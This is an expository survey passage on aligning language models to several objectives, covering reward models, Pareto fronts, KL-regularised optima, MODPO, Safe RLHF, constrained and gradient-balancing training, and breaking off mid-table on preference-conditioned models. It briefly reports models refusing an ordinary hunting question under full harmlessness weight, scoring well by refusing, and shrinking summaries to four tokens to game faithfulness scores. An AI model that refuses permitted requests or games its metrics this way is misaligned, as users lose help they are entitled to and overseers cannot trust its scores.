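# Aligning language models to several objectives: changing model weights or adjusting outputs with a few learned parameters

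## Several objectives, one model: the problem and the places to intervene

Aligning a language model means making the text it produces match what people want. They usually want more than one thing, such as an assistant that is both helpful and harmless, or a summary that is both short and faithful to its source. Multi-objective alignment is research on meeting several such objectives at once. A language model is a neural network that, given the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

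The standard example of conflicting objectives is helpfulness and harmlessness. The two "often stand in opposition to each other", according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers in that study interpreted both words as they saw fit and gave a separate set of judgements for each. Models trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for both. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully and is well organized, while another refuses and mentions the legal risks. Annotators who judge helpfulness should prefer the first, and annotators who judge harmlessness should prefer the second, so no single ranking of the pair can record both judgements.

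Developers can build a compromise between objectives into the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. They can also leave the weights unchanged and adjust the model's outputs, sometimes with a single fitted number.

### Scores, preferences and the Pareto front

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for one objective. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts the annotators' choice. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response *y*₁ beats *y*₂ is σ(r(*y*₁) − r(*y*₂)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With one reward model per objective, each response gets several scores.

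A reward model's name describes its training data better than it describes what its scores measure. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness judgements, on harmlessness judgements and on a mixture of both. The models trained on helpfulness did best on standard helpfulness tests, but those trained on harmlessness did better on adversarial helpfulness tests, which penalise answers that look useful but are imprecise or misleading. The paper also concludes that training one reward model on both objectives moves the conflict inside that model, which is a reason to score the objectives separately and combine the scores later.

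Combining several objectives requires a preference vector, which states how much each one counts. It is a list of nonnegative numbers that sum to one, written w = (w₁, …, w_K) for K objectives. The usual method multiplies the score for each objective by its entry in the vector and adds up the results. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) shows how one model answers a question about which animals one can hunt for fun under three preference vectors. When only helpfulness counts, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With an even split between helpfulness and harmlessness, it gives a similar list and adds that the hunter should check local laws and hold the proper licences. When only harmlessness counts, it declines to answer. The researchers chose this single prompt for illustration, but it shows how the preference vector is meant to change a model's answers, and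 that full priority for harmlessness can mean refusing a question most people would consider ordinary.

A prompt might have three possible responses. Response A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and C, a careful partial answer, scores 0.7 on both. Choosing the best one requires a preference vector, but none is clearly worse than another, because switching between any two lowers the score on one objective. All three are on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse. A fourth response that scored 0.6 on both would be off the front because C scores higher on each objective.

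As Lee and colleagues point out, a model that maximises a weighted sum of the objectives is on the Pareto front if every entry of the preference vector is positive. Any alternative that did better on one objective and at least as well on the rest would have a larger sum, which is impossible. If an entry is zero, the maximiser may not be on the front, because the ignored objective might still improve without making the others worse.

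It is less clear whether weighted sums can reach *every* point on the front. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) treats it as well known that sweeping through preference vectors may miss solutions where the front is not convex, meaning where it bends inwards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that for reinforcement learning the sweep finds all the Pareto-optimal policies (including some that are only weakly so), provided that policies may act at random. The example shows how both can hold. Suppose that C scored only 0.4 on both objectives. Neither A nor B beats it on both objectives, but no weighted sum ever selects it, because its weighted sum is 0.4 under every preference vector, while the better of A and B always has at least 0.5. However, a model that gives A half of the time and B the other half averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats this weaker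 C, so C is no longer on the front. Language models do sample their answers, so the second result fits them more closely, but it concerns randomised policies in general, and a particular network may not be able to produce every mixture.

A more practical problem is that separately trained reward models share no common scale. Adding a constant to one model's scores changes no comparison between responses, but stretching the scores gives that objective more influence. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Swiss-Knife* that when a program ranks candidate responses by a weighted sum of raw scores, an objective's influence is proportional to its entry in the preference vector times the spread of its scores across the candidates. A vector of (0.5, 0.5) therefore need not mean equal influence. They correct for this by subtracting the mean of each objective's scores within the batch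 of candidates and dividing by the standard deviation. Without some such step, it seems to us unsafe to read a preference vector as a statement of priorities.

### The regularised objective and its optimum

A model that only maximised the weighted sum would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. Some responses score high because the reward model is wrong about them, and training finds those errors. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before alignment. The charge is the KL penalty. For one prompt *x*, the task is to choose the distribution π over responses that solves

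$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R_w(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad R_w(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from π_ref. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this objective and describes the penalty as crucial for keeping answers varied and preventing over-optimisation of the reward.

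The problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes three steps, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out compactly for a single reward. Start by writing both terms as one average:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_w(x,y)/\beta\big)}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z(*x*) and divide by it, which gives

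$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_w(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The objective then equals −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log Z(*x*). The second term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the only maximum is at π = π\*. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(weighted reward / β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

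The formula is much older than its use with language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. The formula can also be inverted to recover the reward, up to a constant, from an optimal model and its reference, as β log(π\*/π_ref). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this mapping to train on preference data without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

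Suppose that, for the same three responses, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C, the careful one, 0.2. The preference vector is (0.5, 0.5) and β is 0.1.

| Response | Reference probability | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted reward | Reference × exp(weighted reward / β) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 59.4 | 0.176 |
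| B | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 59.4 | 0.176 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 219.3 | 0.649 |

The probability of C, the least likely response under the reference model, rises to about 0.65, and the probabilities of A and B fall to about 0.18 each. Average helpfulness and average harmlessness both rise from 0.54 to 0.63. Always choosing C would raise both to 0.7, but the penalty of about 0.16 would bring the objective down to 0.539, slightly below the 0.540 for the unchanged reference model. The objective at the optimum is 0.582. The optimum is therefore on the Pareto front only if closeness to the reference model counts as a third objective alongside helpfulness and harmlessness.

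Small changes to the inputs change the probabilities considerably. With β at 1 instead of 0.1, the probability of C rises only to 0.23, while with β at 0.01 it is almost 1. If the preference vector changes to (0.8, 0.2), the probabilities are 0.84 for A, 0.16 for C and almost 0 for B. C is the most likely response only while the entry for helpfulness is between about 0.37 and 0.63. If the harmlessness scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the "equal" preference vector would put more than 99.99% of the probability on B.

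Why not simply compute this distribution? Because Z(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 responses of a hundred tokens. Computing the next-token probabilities exactly is no easier, since the right probability for the next token depends on the reward of every way in which the text could continue. Every method in this field approximates the distribution, restricts it or replaces its goal:

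- Reinforcement learning on the weighted reward approximates it, and so does drawing several responses and keeping the one with the highest weighted score.
- Merging restricts it. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023 that averages the weights of models trained for single objectives, can reach only the models that such averages contain. Any real network imposes a limit of this sort, as Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, stress: the closed form holds over all distributions, while training searches only those that the network can represent, and that search is no longer a well-behaved (concave) problem.
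- Lee and colleagues replace the goal when they train for the preference vectors that the model currently serves worst. So do Karmakar and colleagues, who compare candidates in pairs and give less influence to uncertain scores.

The derivation also gives a way to measure how good an approximation is. The distribution any method produces falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from π\*.

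### Relative importance and minimum levels

The most common alternative to a weighted sum is a constraint, which sets a minimum for an objective such as harmlessness. A weighted sum expresses only relative importance, so with equal weights, losing 0.1 on harmlessness to gain more than 0.1 on helpfulness raises the sum, however low harmlessness already is. Under a constraint, no gain in helpfulness makes up for falling below the minimum, and exceeding the minimum earns no credit.

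Li and colleagues put both into one problem. Some objectives go into the weighted sum. Each of the others has a required average level *b*ⱼ, and enters through a multiplier λⱼ, a nonnegative number that sets how strongly the constraint counts. The optimum keeps the form derived above, with the weighted reward replaced by

$$\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y)+\sum_{j}\lambda_j\,\big(r_j(x,y)-b_j\big).$$

In the example, suppose that an operator wants as much helpfulness as possible, still with β at 0.1, but requires average harmlessness of at least 0.8. A multiplier of about 1.87 on harmlessness achieves this. The model then gives C two-thirds of the time and B one-third, A all but disappears, and average helpfulness is 0.47. A preference vector of roughly (0.35, 0.65) with β lowered to 0.035 would have produced the very same distribution, so one might think that the two formulations differ only in notation.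 For a single fixed set of prompts that is nearly right. The difference appears when something changes. If users start to send riskier prompts, an operator with a fixed preference vector keeps the same exchange rate and sees harmlessness drift, whereas an operator with a constraint keeps the level and has to find a new multiplier. (The level is an average. C itself scores 0.7, below the required 0.8, and the model gives it most of the time.)

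### What a method changes, and how much it learns

Researchers usually sort alignment methods into two groups, which *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) calls training-time and inference-time alignment. Training-time alignment modifies the model's parameters, while inference-time alignment steers the text as the model produces it and so can be used when the weights are frozen or inaccessible. Overman and Bayati (2025) argue in *Conformal Arbitrage* that weight-based methods require retraining and access to the weights, and don't guarantee that a guardrail metric, such as the rate of unsafe answers, will stay within a user's limit. Their own method leaves the models unchanged and fits one threshold that determines when a cautious second model should take over the choice.

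This contrast is useful, but it combines the question of what a method changes with the question of how much it learns. A method can change the model weights, the next-token probabilities or the choice among finished responses. It may learn billions of numbers, a small module such as an adapter (a modest set of extra parameters attached to a frozen model), or a handful of numbers or fewer. What a method changes does not reliably indicate how much it learns.

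| Approach | What it changes | What developers train beforehand | What sets the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run for each preference vector (Zhou and colleagues) | Model weights | One model per preference vector, plus reward models | The preference vector, fixed before training |
| One model that reads the preference vector in its prompt (Lee and colleagues) | Model weights, once | One model, plus reward models | Numbers that the user writes into the prompt |
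| Rewarded soups | Model weights, by averaging | One expert model per objective | A preference vector chosen by hand |
| Multi-objective decoding | Next-token probabilities | One expert model per objective | A preference vector chosen by hand |
| A multiplier for a safety constraint | The score that guides decoding or ranks finished responses | A reward model and a cost model | One number fitted on a calibration set |
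| A threshold between two models (Overman and Bayati) | The choice among candidate responses | Nothing new, if two suitable models exist | One number fitted on a calibration set |

Multi-objective decoding fits the two-way split worst. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine the predictions of several models at every token without changing any model weights during decoding. But each of those models first had to be trained for one objective, and the user picks the preference vector that mixes them, so the vector is not a learned parameter. PARM is another in-between case. As *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes it, the base model stays frozen, while a separately trained reward model takes the preference vector as input and guides the base model's text.

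Researchers sometimes classify the same method differently. Overman and Bayati count rewarded soups among the weight-based strategies. Karmakar and colleagues sort methods by where the objectives are specified, and they group rewarded soups with the methods that leave the model frozen, because the preference vector sits in a separate rule for combining experts. Both placements are reasonable, since training the experts changes weights but moving to a different compromise afterwards requires no further training.

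The number of learned parameters can understate how much training a method depends on. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reduces a safety constraint to a single multiplier and leaves the language model untouched. But the multiplier acts on the scores of a reward model and a cost model, whose score rises with harm, and both are trained networks. Overman and Bayati's threshold needs only a few hundred examples, but it switches between two language models that already have the right tendencies. It is more useful to compare how much must be retrained when the objectives or their balance change, and methods that learn only a few parameters do seem to need much less. They are also limited to what the underlying models offer. If the reference model gave C a probability of zero, the optimum would too, and neither a multiplier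 nor a threshold applied to that model's responses would bring C back.

A developer can combine methods from different rows of the table. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines multi-objective training with guided decoding and finds the two complementary. For objectives that a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics, training brought modest gains and guided decoding brought much larger ones. For more subjective objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty, training already accounted for much of the improvement. This is only one set of experiments, but it suggests that the best place to intervene depends on how trustworthy the scores are as well as on the cost of retraining.

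## Retraining the model for one chosen trade-off

The most direct way to build a compromise into a model is to choose a preference vector and train the model for it. Most early work did this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which normally uses a single reward model. The multi-objective version adds the scores from several reward models and trains the model on only the total. Much of the later research deals with the consequences of using only that total.

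### Reinforcement learning on a weighted sum

The developer starts with one reward model per objective and a copy of the reference model. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. Each reward model scores each response. A program computes the weighted reward and subtracts the KL charge, β log(π/π_ref).
3. The program compares the result with the prediction of a further network, the value function. The difference is the advantage, which is positive when a response turned out better than expected.
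4. An update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), clips the update so that no single step changes these probabilities too far.

Because the model has changed, it must then generate new responses for the loop to continue. Zhou and colleagues consider the procedure unstable and resource-intensive even with one objective, and more so when objectives conflict and each preference vector needs its own model.

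### MODPO: the same target without the loop

In 2023 they proposed multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) as a cheaper route to the same optimum. It starts from the inverted closed-form solution, which expresses the weighted reward through the optimal model's own probabilities. Suppose the developer has pairs of responses that annotators compared on objective *k*, and reward models for the other objectives. Solving the inverted formula for the score on *k* gives

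$$r_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\,r_j(x,y)\Big].$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the intractable Z(*x*) cancels. Writing y⁺ for the response that annotators preferred on objective *k* and y⁻ for the other, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\big(r_j(x,y^+)-r_j(x,y^-)\big)}_{\text{margin}}\Big).$$

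This is the ordinary loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), except for the margin and the division by w_k. The margin brings in the other objectives. It is positive if the preferred response is also better on them, and the model then has to favour that response more strongly to reach the same loss. If the preferred response is worse on them, the margin is negative and the model can favour it less, or even favour the other response.

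In the earlier example, response A scored 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and C scored 0.7 on both. On helpfulness alone, annotators should prefer A to C about 57% of the time, and DPO on those judgements with β at 0.1 would make A about twenty times as likely relative to C as it was in the reference model. With a preference vector of (0.5, 0.5), the margin for a pair in which A won is −0.7. The loss is then lowest when A is about a seventh as likely relative to C as it was in the reference model, because the harmlessness scores outweigh the annotators' votes for A. This is exactly the ratio in the closed-form optimum.

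MODPO needs no reinforcement learning loop because it trains on existing preference pairs. The model computes the probabilities of the texts in those pairs, and gradient descent minimizes a classification loss, without sampling or a value function. The developer still has to train reward models for the other objectives, but can reuse them for every preference vector. The proof that MODPO has the same optimum as weighted-sum reinforcement learning assumes that the Bradley–Terry model and the reward models are correct. It applies to the minimum of an ideal loss and does not show that training a real network will reach that minimum.

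Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. In the controlled version, two existing reward models relabelled the training pairs and later scored the finished models, so the true objectives were known. Across six preference vectors, MODPO's results were at least as good as those of reinforcement learning. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily learn to score well by refusing. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. On a second task, writing long answers to questions about encyclopedia text, it took 9.4 and 34.0 GPU hours respectively. All the evaluations were automatic, either by reward models or by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

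### Training against a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF*, also from 2023, replaces the preference vector with a limit on harm. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The method trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful answers get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The cost model needs the labels because rankings alone would order the answers without giving the meaningful zero that a limit requires.

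Ideally no response would ever have a positive cost. The researchers found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and settled for an average, adding an offset *d* that makes the limit stricter. With J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus *d*, they train the model's parameters θ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big].$$

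Training alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier. While J_C is above zero, the multiplier rises, so the next model update penalizes harm more heavily. Once the model meets the limit, the multiplier falls and training can go back to improving helpfulness. Because the constraint applies to an average over prompts, a very safe refusal to one prompt can still offset a harmful answer to another.

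The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and went through three rounds of data collection and training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked their own models with prompts and added the successful ones to the training data, so the drop in harmful answers reflects the combined effect of the whole programme, not the multiplier alone.

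A separate test within the first round better isolates the effect of the multiplier. The researchers trained models that subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values, 1 and 2, did less well than the adaptive multiplier in GPT-4 evaluations. This is slightly puzzling, because if adaptive training settles on some multiplier, fixing that value from the start defines the same optimum. Either the changing multiplier led training along a better route, or the right value lay between those tested (they tried nothing between 2 and 5), and the experiment doesn't show which. The adaptive version still lets a developer set a limit on the cost without having to guess the multiplier.

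Later work kept the split between reward and cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the alternating scheme to models that read images as well as text, and estimates the current cost with a moving average of the cost model's scores. Chittepu and colleagues list several successors that change the constraint or the training method: HC-RLHF (2025) constrains cost with a high-confidence statistical requirement instead of an average, SafeDPO (2025) removes reinforcement learning, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs.

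### Making the last model the right one

A known weakness of alternating updates is that they can cycle without settling, because each model update depends on the current multiplier and each multiplier update depends on the current model. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple problem in which one side maximises and the other minimises the product of two variables. Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly the variables interact. This factor is always above 1, so the distance keeps growing. With α at 0.1 and σ at 1, it grows by only half a percent per step, but after a thousand steps it is about 145 times as large. The KL penalty makes alignment better behaved than this, but not enough to guarantee convergence for the last model, which is the one developers deploy. Standard results cover the average of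 all the models produced during training.

Their 2026 remedy is optimistic primal-dual training. Each round first predicts the next values of the model and the multiplier, then uses those predictions to compute the actual update. For the multiplier, the practical version replaces the current gradient *g*ₜ with 2*g*ₜ − *g*ₜ₋₁, which assumes the gradient will change by the same amount again. In a toy problem with two possible responses, where the best policy was the reference model itself, ordinary updates kept oscillating while the optimistic ones settled.

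Under the main theorem, the final model and multipliers approach the optimum at a geometric rate. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every constraint by some margin, that rewards are bounded, that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability, and that updates are exact and range over all possible distributions. A corollary extends the result to real networks, under further assumptions about smoothness and the size of the errors in each update, but it guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of that neighbourhood depends partly on the minimum probability. There are about 10^470 possible responses of a hundred tokens, so the minimum cannot exceed 10^−470, which makes it hard to know how large the neighbourhood is in practice.

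All of this concerns the training procedure. A model at the exact optimum would satisfy the limit on average over the training prompts, as scored by the cost model. A statistical test like HC-RLHF's is more relevant to whether the deployed model is safe on new prompts.

The experiment used Alpaca-7B again, with *Safe RLHF*'s published reward and cost models and about 27,000 training prompts. Optimistic training met the safety constraint and ended with higher reward and safety scores than the ordinary version. But the researchers chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The result supports the claim that optimism makes training more robust, but it is weak evidence that carefully tuned training needs optimism.

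### When the total rises and an objective falls

Even when training is stable, the total score can hide a decline in one objective. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, count a run as showing interference when one objective falls below its earlier peak by more than noise and 15% of its range while another improves. They trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, testing nine established ways of combining objectives and one of their own.

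Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, under the same procedure, interference appeared only with the plain weighted sum. Larger models differed in a similar way. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B under one method, while all three objectives improved together on Qwen3-8B.

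Reinforcement learning is unstable even with one objective, so the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it was trained on all three objectives, which suggests that most of the loss came from combining them. The most extreme case was summarisation, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source, since a four-token summary contains very little that could be wrong, but their coverage of it fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

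They explain the mechanism with a covariance law. Consider one small training step of size η that raises the combined score *s*. The change in the average reward for objective *m* is

$$\Delta r_m=\eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}(r_m,\,s)\big]+O(\eta^2).$$

An objective therefore improves if the responses with a high total also tend to score well on that objective, and worsens if they tend to score badly. In the three-response example, with an equal preference vector, helpfulness and harmlessness each have a covariance of about +0.006 with the total under the reference model, so both start to rise. With (0.8, 0.2), the covariance for harmlessness is about −0.11, so harmlessness starts to fall at once. It drops from 0.54 to 0.11 at the optimum for this vector with β at 0.1. In the language model experiments, the covariance can also change sign as the model changes, so an objective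 may improve early and deteriorate later.

The law assumes bounded rewards and a single, sufficiently small step, though the researchers extend it to clipped updates when clipping removes little of the gradient. It describes the effect of the next update rather than the behaviour of the finished model, and it did not predict some of the failures in the researchers' own experiments. In the summarisation task, coverage collapsed even though the covariance was negative on only about 2% of prompts.

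A second theorem, meant to explain why models differ, gives conditions under which the combined score keeps rising towards its maximum. It assumes bounded scores, token probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1, and gradients from different tokens that reinforce each other. The last condition depends on the model and is the least safe to assume. Even when it holds, the theorem guarantees only that the combined score converges, so an individual objective can still fall.

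### Adjusting the balance during training

When a fixed preference vector lets easy objectives crowd out hard ones, the developer can adjust the balance during training. Lu and Jiang's controller, COVER, raises an objective's coefficient whenever that objective's covariance with the update falls below a target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B with the highest target, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and accuracy's drop from its peak shrank from 0.149 to 0.101. By then accuracy's coefficient made up 74% of the total, and conciseness had fallen from 0.959 to 0.859. A low target brought no improvement, and COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarisation. It seems to help when an objective declines slowly enough for the controller to react. Because COVER changes the coefficients, the final preference vector is no longer the one the developer chose.

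An earlier method from the same first author keeps the trade-off the developer chose (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*). It saves the best checkpoints found so far and measures their hypervolume, the volume of the region of outcomes that at least one of them matches or beats. If a new checkpoint enlarges that volume, the method scales up the reward for the next step, using a factor that can range from 0.5 to 2. The factor multiplies the whole weighted sum, so the objectives keep the same relative weights.

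They tried three preference vectors and three reinforcement learning algorithms on Qwen3-8B, again with accuracy, conciseness and clarity as the objectives on mathematics problems. In four of the nine combinations, all three average scores were better than the fixed baseline's. With an accuracy-focused vector and the algorithm GRPO, for example, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 while responses shortened from 701 to 619 tokens. In the other five, at least one score got worse, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise. Their other method, for developers without a preference vector, shifts the coefficients towards objectives whose gradients contribute most to overall progress, and they report that it beat all three fixed baselines. But results depended on the model here too. In the later interference study, Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy under dynamic weighting, while Qwen3-8B-Base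 was the large model that improved on everything.

### Balancing gradients instead of rewards

Other methods use no preference vector and look for updates that improve every objective. They build on the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which computes a gradient for each objective and finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length. If that length is above zero, a small enough step in the average's direction improves all the objectives. If it is zero, no direction improves them all to first order, and the model is at a Pareto stationary point. Finding the average takes on the order of *n*²*d* operations for *n* objectives and *d* parameters, or about 10^12 for ten objectives and ten billion parameters.

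In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) avoid most of that computation with a method called PAMA. They show that the length of the combined gradient is at most the size of the combined advantage times a factor that is the same for every choice of coefficients. So they minimise the square of the combined advantage, (Σ cᵢAᵢ)², where Aᵢ is the advantage for objective *i* and the coefficients cᵢ are nonnegative and sum to one. This convex problem involves only *n* numbers. At the minimum, the combined advantage is zero if the advantages have mixed signs and equals the smallest advantage if they are all positive.

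PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero, a step He and Maghsudi add for stability. They prove that training then converges to a Pareto stationary point, assuming smooth gradients, a learning rate that is not too large and bounded rewards. Like the theorem on optimistic training, this result describes the training procedure. Every Pareto-optimal model is stationary in this sense, but a stationary model can be poor on every objective. The theorem also does not let the developer choose which trade-off training reaches.

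PAMA's reported experiments used models from GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to LLaMA-2 (7 billion), all on a single GPU. On GPT-2, it beat a fixed weighted sum at writing long, positive film reviews. It did badly on mathematics in two other studies. Lu and colleagues had no public code, so they reimplemented it, and their version reached an accuracy of only 0.34 to 0.38, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for fixed preference vectors. Lu and Jiang also report that it "fails to learn". The two studies share a first author, so they are not independent, and a reimplementation may contain mistakes. One possible cause is the closed form. Once negative advantages are set to zero, a zero on any objective makes the combined advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from that example, however good it was on the other objectives.

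*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) applies gradient balancing to DPO, so it needs neither reinforcement learning nor reward models. Plain MGDA gives too much influence to objectives with small gradients, including those the model has already almost satisfied. MGDA-DECOUPLED divides each objective's gradient by its current loss before computing the coefficients, then applies those coefficients to the original gradients. This gives more influence to objectives with a large remaining loss and a small gradient, which are probably far from their optimum. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the method reached the shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal coefficients, while plain MGDA stalled.

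The gains on language models were much smaller. Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 2.6 billion parameters, was trained on a dataset that scores answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4o then compared the model's answers with the best answers in the dataset. MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model, the only statistically significant overall gain among the methods tested. On helpfulness, it won 56.5% of comparisons, while training with equal coefficients won 56.3%. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, a simpler variant that scales every gradient to unit length did better than MGDA-Decoupled on three of the four objectives. These four objectives probably conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do, so any method of balancing them may have little to improve.

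### The cost of changing one's mind

Every method in this section produces one model with one fixed trade-off. A developer who wants a different preference vector, or a stricter limit on harm, has to train another model. Zhou and colleagues needed six models for six preference vectors. At their measured rates, training all six takes about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning. With three objectives and entries in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible preference vectors, and training a model for each would take roughly 264 GPU hours even with MODPO. These figures come from small experiments, and larger models take more compute to train. Each model also takes up storage and needs its own safety evaluation.

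Retraining optimises the model for the same combination of objectives it will be deployed with. In the controlled safety experiment, MODPO beat an alternative that takes less compute, which trains one DPO model per objective and averages their weights, at both KL penalty strengths tested. It also beat training on both sets of judgements at once with a weighted loss. The experiment used only one dataset, with reward models as judges, but it compared the methods directly on the same known objectives. An operator who needs a single model and knows the trade-off in advance has little reason to average weights instead, but one who expects to revise the trade-off every month may accept a slightly worse Pareto front to avoid retraining each time.

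## Training one model that takes the preference as an input

A developer can avoid a separate run for each preference vector by making the vector an input. The single model then has the form π(*y* | *x*, w). It reads the prompt *x* together with a preference vector w, and anyone who wants another trade-off supplies another vector. Training usually maximises an average over vectors drawn from some distribution *p*:

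$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

For any one vector, this is the same regularised objective as before, with the same optimum. But a single network has to come close to all of these optima, and *p* determines which of them get most of the training.

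### How the vector enters the model

The simplest way to give the model a preference is to write it in the input. Lee and colleagues begin the input with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective and then the user's question. Training is the weighted-sum reinforcement learning described earlier, except that a program draws a new preference vector for each prompt and writes it into that sentence. Answers that suit the stated percentages get a higher reward, so the network learns to adjust its answers to those percentages. At inference, going from 80/20 to 20/80 changes a few input tokens but not the model's weights. The next-token probabilities still change because the network computes them from the whole input.

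Rewards-in-Context (RiC, 2024) puts target scores in the prompt instead of the vector and trains by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating given responses. With the three responses from the earlier example, the training data would look like this:

| Input | Response to imitate |
|---|---|
| The question, with helpfulness 1 and harmlessness 0 | A |
| The question, with helpfulness 0 and harmlessness 1 | B |
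| The question, with helpfulness 0.7 and harmlessness 0.7 | C |

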